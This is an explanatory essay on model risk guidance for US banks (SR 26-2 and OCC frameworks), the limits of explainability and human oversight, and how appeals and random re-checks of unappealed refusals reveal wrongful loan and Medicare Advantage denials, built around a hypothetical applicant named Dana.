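For fifteen years American banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and its examples are mostly harms to the bank, such as losses and errors in its accounts. If the bank refuses Dana a loan she would have repaid, it loses the profit on that loan, which nobody there is likely to notice.

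Validation tests whether a model performs as expected. It includes assessing *conceptual soundness*, meaning whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense for its purpose. Reviewers can check the list of points on a scorecard and ask, for instance, why a missed payment earns more than a clean record, but a neural network has no such list. The agencies accept that examining a model's theory is not always practical, and name interpretability measures and comparison with other models as alternatives.

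The bank could use its engineers' knowledge of the network's internal parts here. If they found units that treat a blank field as a sign of wealth, they would have caught a design flaw before it did any harm. Or the bank could compare the network with a scorecard, find that the two rank applicants in much the same order, and approve the network without anyone looking inside it.

*Outcomes analysis* compares the model's outputs with what later happened. Suppose the network gave 2,000 borrowers about a 0.90 chance of repaying, and 1,790 of them (89.5%) repaid. The network's estimates in that range then look sound. The bank has no such figures for applicants with scores like Dana's, because it doesn't lend to them.

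*Ongoing monitoring* checks whether the model still performs well as products, customers and markets change. For example, a network trained when jobs were plentiful may underestimate defaults in a recession, and the bank should notice the error as missed payments accumulate.

A good validation report also lists what the model does badly. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation, and they advise people who use a model's output to supplement it with other information. If the report included a warning that the network was trained on few applicants like Dana, that warning would be more useful to her than the overall pass, but the bank writes the report for its own managers.

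Some rules that decide applications may never go through this kind of validation. The agencies' definition of a model excludes deterministic rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A rule that automatically refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy might therefore not count as a model, even though it decides the application.

### What changed in 2026

SR 26-2 is not enforceable. The agencies say that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it, but they may still act on violations of law, or on "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from managing model risk badly. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC issued a rule defining that phrase. The OCC now wants examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation, so examiners are probably less likely to criticize a bank for poor records of how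 its network works.

The OCC also rescinded its 2021 handbook on model risk, which required banks to determine whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. At the same time, it rescinded guidance from 1997 on examining credit-scoring models.

The new guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which can take actions by itself. It applies to Dana's network because the network only estimates a probability, but it would not apply to a language model that read her bank statements and recommended a decision. The agencies tell banks to choose controls for such systems through their general risk management. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to sort out many of their concerns about AI themselves.

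In April the agencies promised to issue, "in the near future", a request for information on banks' use of AI. On 9 July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned, and there is no clear sign that the agencies have published it since.

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, gives the agency's examiners a framework for AI but creates no new requirements for banks. Its title comes from the US administration's new term for AI. It deals mainly with generative and agentic systems, and mentions credit decisions among their uses. It suggests that banks classify a system by the consequences of failure, the authority they have given it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments might be riskier than an advanced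 model that only helps staff with drafting. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists explainability among the factors that could affect the classification, along with the effect on customers and whether the decision is reversible.

### Challenging a model and challenging a decision

Bank regulators use the term *effective challenge* to mean critical analysis of a model by objective experts who can get it changed, which is different from contesting a decision. Under SR 26-2, these experts need relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation for their objections to have an effect. They usually work for the bank and can see the code, the training data and the test results, whereas Dana has only a letter and her own papers.

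Either challenge can succeed without helping the other. An expert might show that the network underrates seasonal workers. The bank might then retrain the network without telling any of the seasonal workers it refused last year. Dana might prove that the card debt isn't hers and get her loan without finding any fault in the network, which treated the debt as it should treat a real one.

The requirements for effective challenge help to show what Dana lacks. The agencies evidently think that criticism does little to control a model if the critic has no expertise or standing. A refused applicant is independent of the bank but usually has neither expertise nor standing, so her right to challenge a decision may be of little use unless someone supplies them.

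### Explanations for supervisors and for customers

In a 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed model-risk guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. They found that existing guidelines do not explicitly cover a firm's responsibility to the customers affected by a model's results. They think guidelines should cover it, including simple explanations and channels for complaints and redress, because neglecting it could seriously damage a firm's reputation. That reason may persuade a bank's risk department, but it makes Dana's claim depend on how much she could damage the firm's reputation.

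The agencies have since replaced or rescinded the American documents covered in that review. SR 26-2 doesn't fill the gap, because its advice on validation, governance and documentation addresses the needs of people working for the bank.

Much like Dhar and colleagues, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues treat global explanations as mainly for developers, validators and regulators, and local ones as mainly for customers. Official definitions of explainability differ in a similar way. The OCC's 2021 definition was about how well bank personnel understood a system's processes and results. The definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, is about whether the people affected can understand how the system reached its result. Dana's bank could easily meet the OCC's definition without meeting the OECD's.

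This division reasonably describes what each group needs most, but supervisors also have reason to examine local explanations. Suppose a fault in the bank's letter-writing software makes every refusal letter name the wrong factor. The network and every plot and test report about it may still be fine. Only someone who compares individual letters with the decisions they explain would find the fault.

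### When a supervisor might accept less explanation

Guidelines on model risk generally ask for more scrutiny of riskier models, and complexity is one of the things that makes a model risky. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find this somewhat ironic, because it makes explainability matter most for the models that lack it. They suggest letting banks use some complex models that do not fully meet a supervisor's standards of explainability, on four conditions:

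- The model performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler, more traditional ones.
- It falls short of the standard only to a limited extent.
- The supervisor takes into account how risky the model's use is.
- The bank adopts sufficient safeguards.

A bank can measure a model's performance, although nobody has settled how much better is significant. It is much harder to show that a gap in explainability is limited. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that there are no universally accepted measures of whether an explanation is correct or complete, and that a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to settle for "yes, to a certain extent". A bank could easily sway such a loose judgement with a confident presentation.

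Consumer lending also looks like a poor candidate for an exception. Supervisors typically set higher standards of explainability where a firm will probably have to explain its decisions to customers or regulators, and a lender has to explain every refusal. A bank would probably find it easier to get an exception for a model that flags unusual payments for staff to investigate.

### What each control catches

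Suppose Dana's bank gets an exception anyway and adopts all the safeguards in the proposal. It must first justify using the network. To do this, it builds the best scorecard it can as a *challenger model*, a rival to the network, and compares the two in several scenarios, including a recession. Suppose that when each model accepts the same number of people, 4.0% of the scorecard's borrowers default and 3.6% of the network's do. The network then avoids 40 defaults per 10,000 loans.

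This comparison identifies complexity that brings no benefit. If the network had failed it, the bank would have used the scorecard, and Dana could have seen her own row of points. If the network passes, the comparison doesn't help her directly, but it leaves the bank with another model to run on her file. If the scorecard would have approved her, an officer has some reason to review the decision.

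Stability testing checks whether a model's results stay consistent as conditions vary. Repeating the same input is a useful test of a language model, which chooses its words partly at random, but it shows little about Dana's network, which gives her file 0.76 every time. Small changes to the input are more informative. If another 100 dollars of income would raise her score to 0.83, her refusal starts to look like an accident. The bank would have to test this on her own file. Even a stable score may be wrong if the debt belongs to someone else.

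The bank can catch faults that affect many people by monitoring outputs. Suppose it normally refuses 3,000 of every 10,000 applicants, and one month it refuses 4,500. Its engineers might discover that a data supplier has started sending monthly incomes instead of annual ones. But a debt on the wrong person's file only raises the number of refusals from 3,000 to 3,001. Morrison Foerster report that the OCC's framework suggests monitoring rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. That is good advice, but the bank can't count debts on the wrong files until somebody tells it about them.

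Human oversight might mean a human "in the loop", who approves each output before the bank acts on it, or a human "on the loop", who watches the system and can intervene. Someone on the loop mostly notices large failures and would have no reason to open Dana's file. An officer in the loop would open it and might see that her bank statements show no payments on a $6,000 card debt. This could help her before she complained, if the officer has time to read the papers and authority to disagree with the score.

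A *circuit breaker* stops the model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions, for instance if it refuses more than half of one day's applicants. It acts faster than a monthly report, so a sudden fault affects fewer people. The bank could also set one for individual files, so that an application unlike anything in the training data went to an officer. That would protect someone with very unusual finances, but Dana's forty entries look ordinary even with the wrong debt among them, so the network would still refuse her.

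Limits on use keep a model away from decisions where its faults would do the most harm. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex models only for certain risks when banks calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. A lender could apply the same idea to refusals, for example by letting the network approve everyone above 0.80 and sending the rest to the scorecard, so that nobody lost a loan solely because of a score the bank can't explain. If the scorecard refused Dana, she could read her points. An American bank might still have to give reasons from both stages. The bank would also lose some of the network's advantage, because the scorecard would approve some people whom the network correctly rates as too risky.

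The bank would also have to be ready to withdraw the network quickly if someone found a serious flaw. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest this for models that could significantly affect a bank's soundness or its customers' interests. For a quick withdrawal, the bank needs a working replacement, such as the scorecard from the original comparison, and a manager with the authority to switch to it.

Being ready to withdraw a model limits the damage once another control has found a fault, but it doesn't help find faults. Suppose a bank learns in June that an error has been lowering some applicants' scores since January, and that it wrongly refused 600 people as a result. Withdrawing the model protects later applicants, but it doesn't help those 600 unless the bank also reruns their applications and writes to them.

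### Insurance, Britain, Canada and the Emirates

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors pays more attention to customers in its 2025 paper on AI, judging by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' summary. It wants supervisors to make insurers explain outcomes meaningfully, especially where a system materially affects consumers or where the insurer uses it to meet a legal requirement. It considers explanations particularly important for claims decisions and disputes about them. An insurer that can't explain a highly complex system well enough should consider and document other safeguards, such as better data management and human oversight. It could also use complex systems only to check and fine-tune traditional models.

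In one of the association's sample explanations, a motorist learns that her driving history had a 40% impact on her premium, her type of vehicle 30% and her location 20%. This would at least help her see which records to check. But the percentages come from SHAP, so they depend on which average customer the insurer compared her with, and the sample omits that.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, published principles for banks in May 2023. It counts a lack of explainability as one source of model complexity, and expects banks to tell a model's users and other stakeholders about its merits and limitations. Canada's financial supervisor, in the November 2023 draft of its Guideline E-23, expected validators to ensure that relevant stakeholders could understand the model. The final guideline may differ. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues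 reviewed both texts and found no explicit coverage of duties to customers, though one could call Dana a stakeholder under either.

The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter about models that banks buy from third parties. A bank that doesn't fully understand such a model must not consider it fit for purpose. The old American guidance let banks rely more on benchmarking and on testing how outputs respond to changed inputs. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms, half of respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from third parties. If banks in the Emirates are in a similar position, their central bank's rule would exclude many of the models on the market.

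### What a supervisor cannot waive

A supervisor can relax its own standard of explainability, but it can't exempt a bank from a statute. The exceptions that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose would apply to guidelines on model risk. They also observe that poor explainability would make it harder for firms to meet their duties to customers. That is true in practice, but complexity is no excuse under the Court of Justice's case law or the American credit rules. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies will not criticise a bank for departing from SR 26-2, but they can still act on violations of law. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's framework, using AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations.

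If an authority declines to enforce a duty, the duty will be much less useful to many applicants. But it still exists, and someone may be able to enforce it in court, as CK did in Austria.

A bank can also satisfy its supervisor without satisfying the law on giving reasons, or the other way round. Suppose Dana's bank is in Vienna and nobody understands its network well enough to meet the supervisor's standard. The bank might still meet its duty to her under the GDPR with a counterfactual. Now suppose the bank is in Chicago and its validators understand the network well enough to satisfy any supervisor, but can't reliably identify the principal reasons for one refusal. Even with a waiver from the supervisor, the bank would have to find a way to do so or stop using the network to refuse people.

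## Appeals, human review and checks on decisions nobody appeals

If Dana's bank can't explain why its network refused her a loan, it can ask a loan officer to decide her application again. The officer would read her papers, apply the bank's lending rules and write down why she should or shouldn't have the loan. That could give Dana most of what she wants from a justification. But it works only if she appeals, which most people don't do, and if the officer really makes a new decision.

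### A second decision with its own reasons

Suppose the bank's rules limit combined rent and debt payments to half of a borrower's monthly income. Dana takes home 3,000 dollars a month. Her rent is 1,100, the new loan would cost about 320, and the officer allows 180 for payments on the card debt. The total is 1,600, which is 100 over the limit, so the officer refuses her and sends her the rule and the figures.

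Dana can now see what to dispute. If the card debt isn't hers, the total falls to 1,420 and she gets the loan under the same rule. She could also object that the limit is too strict, although the officer probably can't change it.

Henin and Le Métayer built a formal version of this in 2021. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, it lets people contest a decision using norms and justifications, and includes a tool called Algocate that generates evidence for and against the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues think the idea is sound but hard to put into practice, because someone first has to write every norm in logical form and rank the strength of the arguments. For example, the bank would have to decide in advance whether ten years without a missed payment outweighs being 100 dollars over the limit. A loan officer can decide this when a case comes up, though two officers might reach different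 decisions.

People also need to know about norms before they appeal. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) point out that people deciding whether to contest a decision need to know the system's purpose as well as how it weighs its inputs. They think research on explainable AI has mostly supplied information about how systems weigh inputs.

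A workable test of the officer's justification is whether Dana can check the reason and answer it. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* that automated decisions are acceptable only if they are justified in the eyes of the people who receive them. Taken literally, that standard is less workable. It seems too strict, since some people will never accept a refusal, and it may also be too lenient, since others will accept a bad reason that sounds official.

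Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that the algorithm itself should help people understand why its decision is correct, and that this would serve them better than transparency. If the bank's network can't do that, the officer's letter can, but only for the officer's decision, because the network may have given Dana 0.76 for reasons unrelated to the limit on debt payments.

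Often this won't matter much to Dana, who mainly wants to know whether she should get the loan. But it matters a great deal if she suspects the network counted her ethnicity against her. An officer who finds a good reason to refuse her hasn't answered that complaint, and the bank would still have to test the network. Even if the officer approves the loan after two months, Dana has gone two months without the money because of a decision nobody has explained.

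### When a reviewer only repeats the model

*Designing for Contestation* (2021), which draws on the law governing decisions by public bodies, raises the question of whether an algorithmic review would produce the same result. With Dana's network it certainly would, because the same file always scores 0.76. An officer can also repeat the network's decision, though less obviously. Officers will probably confirm most refusals if they see the score first, have five minutes and the same forty entries, and must write a memo only when they disagree with the network.

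The bank can make this less likely by hiding the score until the officer has written a provisional decision, giving the officer Dana's own documents, and requiring reasons for upholding a refusal as well as for reversing one. It can also slip in some files with known mistakes and see how many the officers catch.

Such tests are worthwhile because human oversight has a poor record. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and proposals. Some restricted decisions made solely by an algorithm, some relied on officials' discretion, and the most demanding called for "meaningful" oversight. That usually meant that officials could overrule the algorithm, understood how it worked and considered all the relevant information. Green concluded that the vast majority of research suggested people could not reliably do what any of these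 policies required.

Some people in this research trusted the algorithm too much. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were. Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong. Training and explicit instructions to check an automated system didn't get rid of the problem.

In other cases, people made decisions worse by overruling the algorithm. Judges in several parts of the United States often rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. This is a problem for official guidance that treats a decision as fully automated if the human nearly always agrees with the algorithm, because a reviewer who disagrees more often is more independent but may also be wrong more often.

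Giving reviewers an explanation of the algorithm's output did not reliably help. In some studies, explanations made people trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. In another, seeing how a model worked made people worse at noticing its mistakes. So Dana's bank shouldn't assume that attaching a SHAP chart to her refusal will help an officer review it better.

In at least one encouraging case, staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Green's evidence also ends in 2021, and much of it is about people who saw a recommendation while making the original decision. An officer hearing an appeal starts with a complaint and perhaps some new documents, which should make a mistake easier to find. We therefore can't tell from this research how often appeals correct errors, but a bank that relies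 on its reviewers should be able to show that it has tested them.

An applicant's satisfaction isn't good evidence that the review worked. Green cites studies in which people considered algorithms' decisions less trustworthy and less fair than human ones, and found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanizing. Dana might therefore feel better treated after an officer reviewed her case, even if the officer only repeated the score.

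Green also criticises the *Loomis* ruling, which allowed a judge to consider a risk score because the sentence would have been the same without it. Scores can only improve sentences by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use them if they may only inform sentences that judges would have passed anyway. Dana's bank can avoid this problem by using the network for first decisions and having officers decide appeals without it.

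### What a working appeal needs

In 2021, *Conceptualising Contestability* observed that ethical guidelines for AI recommended letting people contest decisions but did not describe the process. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that she was refused because she has too little credit history and too much debt for her income. She understands the refusal but has no way to challenge it. The paper proposes a right to evidence that applies before a case reaches court, because most disputes about algorithmic decisions take place in administrative appeals, in workplaces and on online platforms.

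For Dana, a working appeal would need at least the following:

| Requirement | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The data the bank used about her | She never finds out that someone else's debt is on her file |
| A way to correct the data | Her next application fails because of the same entry |
| A chance to submit new facts | The bank ignores her signed contract for a better job, because the network has no input for it |
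| A test of the model on changed inputs | Nobody knows whether the correction alone would have got her the loan |
| A reviewer with authority and time | The officer sees the mistake but can't reverse the refusal, or doesn't see it |
| A deadline for the bank | She wins after the car she wanted to buy has gone |
| Suspension of the decision where the harm is irreversible | Someone appealing the loss of a benefit is evicted before she wins |

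The first four let Dana use most of the evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues think can overturn a decision. The researchers acknowledge that answering everyone who sends in new facts could be expensive for a bank. They also leave open who should supply the evidence when the two sides' interests conflict, and who should mediate.

Suspending a decision during an appeal makes sense when the institution is taking something away. A welfare office can keep paying a benefit until it has decided the appeal, though it may not get the money back if the claimant loses. Suspending a loan refusal would mean lending the money, so a quick decision on the appeal is the best Dana can hope for.

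Even a well-designed procedure may not reach the people who most need it. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* followed people in the United States and India from applying to appealing. Those who were denied needed to know why, but knowing wasn't enough for them to contest the decision. Some were afraid to challenge it, and some had no access to legal knowledge. The researchers also question whether human review is enough to make an algorithmic process accountable. Yurrita et al. (2025) describe contestable systems as both open and responsive to human intervention. A bank that publishes an address for appeals is open to them, but it is responsive only if a good appeal changes the decision.

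### What overturned appeals show

American health insurers have to report what happens to some appeals against their decisions. Medicare Advantage is the privately run part of Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people. Its insurers often require *prior authorization*, which is their approval of a treatment in advance. The appeal figures don't separate decisions made by software from those made by staff, so they are evidence about appeals in general, not about AI in particular.

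In 2024, these insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. KFF found that people appealed 11.5% of the denials and that the insurers overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials, at least partly. Appeals therefore changed about 380,000 decisions, while about 3.6 million denials were not appealed.

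The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) has studied care after a hospital stay in more detail. Its *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers June 2024 requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) adds the inspector general's figures for two other kinds of care. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

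| Type of care | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | All denials overturned on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Patients and doctors choose which denials to appeal, and they probably appeal more often when they have a strong case, so we can't conclude that 95% of all the nursing denials were wrong. Among the three kinds of care after a hospital stay, the one with the fewest appeals had the highest success rate, as we would expect if people mostly appealed their strongest cases, though the three also differ in other ways.

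An overturned denial may not have been a mistake, either. Sometimes the original request lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. The insurer may also reverse its decision to avoid the next stage of appeal. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and KFF notes that losing there would count against the plan's official star rating.

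Even if every nursing appeal had reached the right result, we would know whether the denial was right in only 18% of cases. The share of nursing denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 17%, if all the unappealed denials were correct, to 99%, if none were. The inspector general concludes more cautiously that insurers initially denied some patients care they needed and that the unappealed denials are a cause for concern.

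The newest figures are even less informative about errors. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that six large Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials of non-urgent requests in 2025. Insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals, so one that reversed two denials out of three would report the same rate as one that reversed 20,000 out of 30,000. The 67% figure also covers fewer insurers than the 80.7% for 2024, so it doesn't show that appeals have become less successful.

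### Deciding unappealed cases again

A bank that wants to know how many of its refusals are wrong has to look at refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose Dana's bank refuses 10,000 people in a year, and 600 of them should have been approved under its own lending rules. If 10% of the 600 appeal and reviewers correct 80% of those cases, 48 people get their loans. The other 552 don't, and 540 of them never appealed.

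Suppose 20 people whom the bank rightly refused also appeal, and all of them lose. The bank then overturns 48 of the 80 refusals appealed, or 60%, although only 6% of all its refusals were wrong.

Now suppose independent officers take 500 of the 10,000 refusals at random and decide them again, without seeing the network's scores. If they judge correctly, they will find about 30 errors. That gives an estimate of 6%, with a margin of about 2 percentage points either way:

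1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 500) ≈ 0.021

The bank would learn that it had wrongly refused somewhere between 400 and 800 people. Its appeals had revealed only 48.

The estimate depends heavily on how accurate the officers are. If they missed one wrong refusal in five and objected to one correct refusal in twenty, they would catch 24 of the 30 wrong refusals but also report about 24 of the 470 correct ones as errors. The bank would put its error rate at nearly 10% instead of 6%. Having two officers decide each file separately, with a third to settle disagreements, would reduce this problem.

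These error rates are also a reason not to have the officers redo all 10,000 refusals. They would correct 480 of the 600 wrong ones but also approve 470 people who didn't meet the bank's rules. Among the 80 people who appealed, the officers would correct 48 refusals and wrongly approve about one person. Appeals direct officers to the cases where a review is most likely to help, but they don't help people who were wrongly refused and never appeal.

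HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) reports a check of this kind. Reviewers examined a random sample of 247 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued during one week of June 2019. Specialists checked the denials against Medicare's coverage rules, and doctors judged whether patients needed the treatment when that was in question. One doctor could find a treatment unnecessary, but three had to agree that it was necessary, so the method favored the insurers.

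The reviewers estimated that 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%). According to KFF, insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials in the same year. Using that overturn rate as an estimate for all denials would have overstated the error rate about sixfold.

Only 2.8% of all denials were both mistaken under the rules and reversed within three months. So roughly four in five mistaken denials were still in force, although the sample is too small for a precise figure.

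A check like this needs a clear rule to apply. One insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare's rules contained no such limit, and the doctors found that the patient couldn't walk safely with only a cane. But in several cases, the guidance from Medicare's administrators wasn't detailed enough for the inspector general to tell whether they would have allowed the insurer's extra criteria.

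Dana's bank can check its refusals against its own lending rules, but it can't learn how many of the people it refuses would have repaid unless it lends to some of them.

### Which controls help a particular person

| Control | Someone who appeals | Someone wrongly refused who doesn't appeal | Later applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh decision on appeal | Yes | No | Only if the bank looks for the cause of the mistake and repairs it |
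| Random re-decision of 500 in 10,000 | Only if the bank picks their case, a 1 in 20 chance | Only if the bank picks their case | Yes, if the bank repairs what it finds |
| Reopening every case affected by a known fault | Yes, if the fault affected them | Yes, if the fault affected them | No, they need the repair |
| Validation and monitoring of the model | No | No | Yes, if they lead to a repair |

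Random checks, like most of model risk management, mainly protect applicants as a group, but they can also help individuals if the bank follows up on what it finds. In the inspector general's study, reviewers asked an insurer about one denied claim for 108 dollars of physical therapy. The insurer found that its system had used the wrong tax number for the provider, and reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other claims. Dana's bank could likewise search for other applicants it refused because of debts belonging to someone with the same name. But an isolated typing error leaves no pattern to search for, so it would be found only if the applicant appealed or happened to be in the sample.

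### An order of preference

An institution that has to justify refusals should consider its options in this order:

1. Use a model whose reasons it can state.
2. If a more complicated model is clearly better, give each person reasons that it has tested on their own case.
3. If it can't find reasons that pass such tests, have a person decide afresh and give reasons for the new decision.
4. If it can't provide a proper fresh decision, don't automate the decision.

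A readable model comes first because it helps people who never appeal. All 10,000 refused applicants could check their own points for mistakes, though they would still have to appeal to get a mistake corrected.

Tested local reasons come next because the institution can send them to everyone it refuses. In Dana's case, the bank should at least test the factors it plans to name, using her application and similar ones. If her explanation fails these tests, the bank should send her case to an officer without waiting for her to appeal. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise a similar rule in international guidance for insurers, under which an AI system that can't provide enough confidence in unexpected conditions should fail safely or pass the case to a human.

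Human judgement comes third here mainly because reviewers also make mistakes and, if they act only on appeal, will never see most of the people wrongly refused. Where a mistake could do serious harm, the institution should have a person decide before any refusal takes effect, even if nobody asks. At half an hour each, the 10,000 files would take 5,000 hours a year, or about three full-time officers. At the error rates in the example, the officers would also approve 470 people who didn't qualify. A bank might reasonably find that too expensive, while a welfare office might accept it because leaving someone without an income usually does more harm than paying someone who doesn't qualify.

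Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that an institution should automate a decision if it can't give people enough support to contest it. Before a public agency automates a decision, Green would require it to justify in writing why an algorithm suits that decision, give evidence that its form of human oversight works, and obtain public approval. If an algorithm leaves out something the decision requires and the agency can't fix that, Green thinks the agency should stop using it.

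Returning to human decisions has drawbacks too. Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms can predict some outcomes more accurately, fairly and consistently than officials do. An institution can keep some of that benefit by automating only approvals, which the people approved seldom need to contest. Every other case would then need to be decided by someone with the time to read the file and the authority to approve it.
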